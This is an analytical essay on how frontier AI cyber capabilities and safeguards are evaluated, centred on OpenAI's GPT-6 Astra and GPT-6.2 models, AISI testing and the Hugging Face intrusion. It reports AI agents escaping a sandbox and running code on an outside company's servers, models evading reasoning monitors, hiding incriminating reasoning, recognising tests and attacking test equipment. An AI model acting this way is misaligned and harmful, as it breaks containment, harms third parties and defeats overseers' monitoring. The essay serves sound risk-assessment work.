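Evidence about monitoring has to cover both accuracy and speed. Suppose an attack requires 40 harmful answers and the monitor has an independent 5% chance of catching each one. The attacker has only about a 13% chance of getting all 40 without an alert, so even a weak monitor can be useful against a long attack. But the alert has to reach someone in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so staff who reviewed alerts a day later would often be too late. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face intrusion a week after it happened and has since added more monitoring of its agents.

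Some of this monitoring relies on the model's written reasoning, which has become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. These tests measured what the model could do when asked. In ordinary tests, it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules.

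Vetting can fail because the developer approves the wrong person or because an attacker takes over an approved account. A developer could test the first by having outsiders submit false applications, and the second by simulating a stolen account and measuring how long staff take to notice. The developer also has to protect the model's weights, since a thief could run the model without the developer's monitoring and might be able to remove its refusals. OpenAI encrypts saved versions of Astra and limits who can use them.

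This vetting doesn't help if a model attacks someone without a malicious user. OpenAI treats this as a separate risk. Its framework suggests that a developer could argue that the model reliably follows its instructions, that oversight will catch harmful actions, or that the system gives the model no way to carry them out. It also suggests arguing that the model can't act autonomously, but a developer can't say this about a model that has completed a 15-hour attack by itself.

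A few weeks of testing can't show that no attacker will get past the safeguards during months of public use, so a developer's protection argument is never really finished. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that engineers in other industries keep a safety case up to date until they retire the system. For an AI model, this would mean revising the argument whenever someone found a new jailbreak or the monitors missed a case of misuse.

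Outside evaluators can test safeguards as well as capabilities. Testing safeguards requires the released version, permission to attack it, and time to develop new jailbreaks after the developer fixes the first ones. OpenAI's framework provides for outside safeguard testing where good tests are available, particularly for models above its High threshold.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat, and needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it. A model reaches the Critical level in cyber security if it meets either of two criteria:

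- Without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against a well-protected target.

OpenAI first gave this rating to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its most direct evidence for the first criterion came from tests that its own experts supervised. According to OpenAI's system card, the experts gave the model a goal, source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, but no ideas about where to look. After 29 hours, the model had broken into a web browser and escaped the sandbox that normally contains such attacks. The experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked the model to adapt its attack to that release. It succeeded after 12 more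 hours. In another test, the model gained higher privileges on a well-protected operating system in at most 12 hours.

These results are strong evidence that the model can defeat software that specialists have spent years securing. But the criterion refers to "many" critical systems, and the card gives detailed results for only two, so OpenAI still had to use judgement. Irregular also found that the model had no success against fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's results. The set-up may explain some of the difference, because Irregular's tests had no public internet access, while OpenAI concentrated a lot of effort on a few products.

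OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes its conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol both meet the Critical threshold. AISI published its Zero Energy results two weeks after the system card. Thesis9 reports that AISI thought the results supported the rating, especially on the second criterion.

The test fits that criterion fairly well, because the models received only a goal and had to find their own route through a network that specialists had secured. But because of the router error, they didn't have to break in from outside, so AISI didn't see a complete attack. Nobody responded to alerts, which made the target less well protected than some real companies. These gaps are unlikely to change the rating, since a model needs to meet only one criterion and OpenAI had separate evidence for the first.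 When the evidence is borderline, rating a model too high is also safer than rating it too low, because rating it too high leads to unnecessary precautions.

### The decision to release GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9 relays OpenAI's statement to *The Guardian* that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards on riskier cyber requests and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. Through its Daybreak programme, OpenAI gives approved security specialists a version that refuses fewer requests, though it still monitors them. The company is therefore relying mainly on refusals and monitoring to limit misuse by ordinary users, and more on vetting when it gives access to specialists.

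AISI's result supports OpenAI's view that the model needs strong protections. It provides no evidence that the protections are strong enough, because AISI switched them off. A headline saying that a government institute confirmed OpenAI's assessment would be accurate about the model's capability but could easily mislead readers about the risk of releasing it.

Public evidence about the protections is mixed. According to OpenAI's account, as summarised by the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz, both GPT-6.2 models were less resistant to jailbreaks than before. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse, which Mowshowitz considers only a partial solution. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests, and it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in safety tests less reassuring.

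OpenAI's detailed case for its safeguards is in an internal report. When it released GPT-6 Astra, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed that report and made a recommendation, company leaders made the decision, and the public received a summary. OpenAI says it left out details that could help attackers, which is a reasonable concern. But the people who judged the safeguards sufficient work for the company that sells the model, and without those details outsiders can't check most of their reasoning.

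The same lack of detail makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rules in the months before Astra's release. The April 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back a large training run until 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later. The pauses are evidence that the rules had some effect, but an outsider would need to see the new standard to judge whether OpenAI had met it.

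The framework also covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The theft of one small company's customer database is far below this level. OpenAI's safeguards also cover lesser harms, but a release could satisfy the framework and still lead to more break-ins of that size.

Stricter safeguards would reduce this risk but also hinder defenders, who often make the same requests as attackers. OpenAI warned before GPT-6 Astra's release that its protections would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. If defenders have to wait while attackers use an unrestricted open-weight model, some of the benefit is lost. Such delays could affect work like the trial with government code, in which the participants fixed every critical weakness they found.

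### Comparing tests with real attacks

In late 2025, tests suggested that models couldn't yet run an intrusion by themselves. In the same period, Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, a real intrusion campaign in which attackers used a frontier model.

These facts are consistent, because people supplied the judgement that the model lacked. Irregular concluded that the model had made a skilled team faster and more effective. A developer who relied on an inability argument based only on autonomous runs would have missed this. But the campaign isn't evidence that a beginner could have done the same with that model. It also can't show exactly how much the model contributed, since no similar team attempted the same campaign without it.

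The Hugging Face intrusion involved no malicious user. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. OpenAI noted in its technical report that the models lacked the cyber safeguards of its released products. Based on later tests, it believes those safeguards would have prevented the intrusion. Even if OpenAI is right, having safeguards on released products did not protect Hugging Face, because the harm happened before any release decision. A developer who assesses only the risk of releasing a model can therefore miss the risk of training and testing it.

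It is doubtful that capability scores alone would have predicted the intrusion. OpenAI has since reported results from Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software that keep models contained. Three of them involve proxies that control outgoing traffic, and the agents in the incident had escaped through a proxy. GPT-6 Astra's system card gives these results:

| Type of target | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
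|---|---|---|
| Software that runs other programs | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Software that reads files | 0 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Proxies | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score alone was weak evidence that an escape was unlikely. Three proxies are too few to show much, and the incident involved a more capable prototype and about 1,200 agents that could share what they learned. A test of skill also can't show whether a model will decide to attack an outsider. OpenAI's later test with planted shortcuts is much closer to what went wrong. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the surrounding equipment in more than half of the runs.

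Irregular observes that people often dismiss good test results as artificial and real incidents as anecdotal, and argues that the two are more convincing together. That argument is fair when the question is whether the capability exists. It is much harder to estimate from incidents how many attacks a given score will lead to, because investigators know only about attacks that somebody discovered and disclosed. Developers can look for misuse of a closed model in their own records, but they have no such records for a model that people have downloaded.

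### Whether tests overstate or understate the risk

Some critics say cyber tests overstate the risk because nobody defends the test network. For that reason, a score from an undefended network shouldn't be treated as the chance of success against a bank with a full-time security team. The criticism is less reassuring for other organisations. Suppose a model succeeds against 90% of companies that ignore alerts and 20% of those that respond, and 40% of companies respond. It would succeed against 62% of companies chosen at random. But an attacker who can tell which companies ignore alerts can attack only those and succeed 90% of the time.

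Defenders don't always make a large difference when they do respond, as the experiments with AI defenders showed. Evaluators can best answer this criticism by testing with and without defenders and reporting both results. Until they do this routinely, a score from an undefended network is most useful for judging the risk to organisations with weak defences.

Other critics say that tests understate the risk, because evaluators have limited time while attackers can keep improving their methods for months. OpenAI accepts much of this and treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do. The government code trial also supports the criticism, because participants found that how they organised the work mattered more than which leading model they used, and attackers can discover the same thing.

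Evaluators also give models advantages that most attackers lack. They switch off the safeguards, use well-designed scaffolds and let the model fail repeatedly without consequences. Defenders can improve over time too, sometimes by using the same models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. A careful test may therefore overstate what an ordinary criminal could do in the week of the release and understate what a skilled group could do six months later.

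Both criticisms can apply to the same result, because one is about the target's defences and the other is about the model's ability. The result can overstate the risk to a well-defended company while understating what a patient attacker could do with the model. The developer of a closed model can repeat the tests after release as scaffolds improve, and tighten the safeguards or withdraw access if the results show a greater risk. The developer of an open-weight model can't take back the copies that people have downloaded, so it has to allow for better scaffolds before it publishes the weights.
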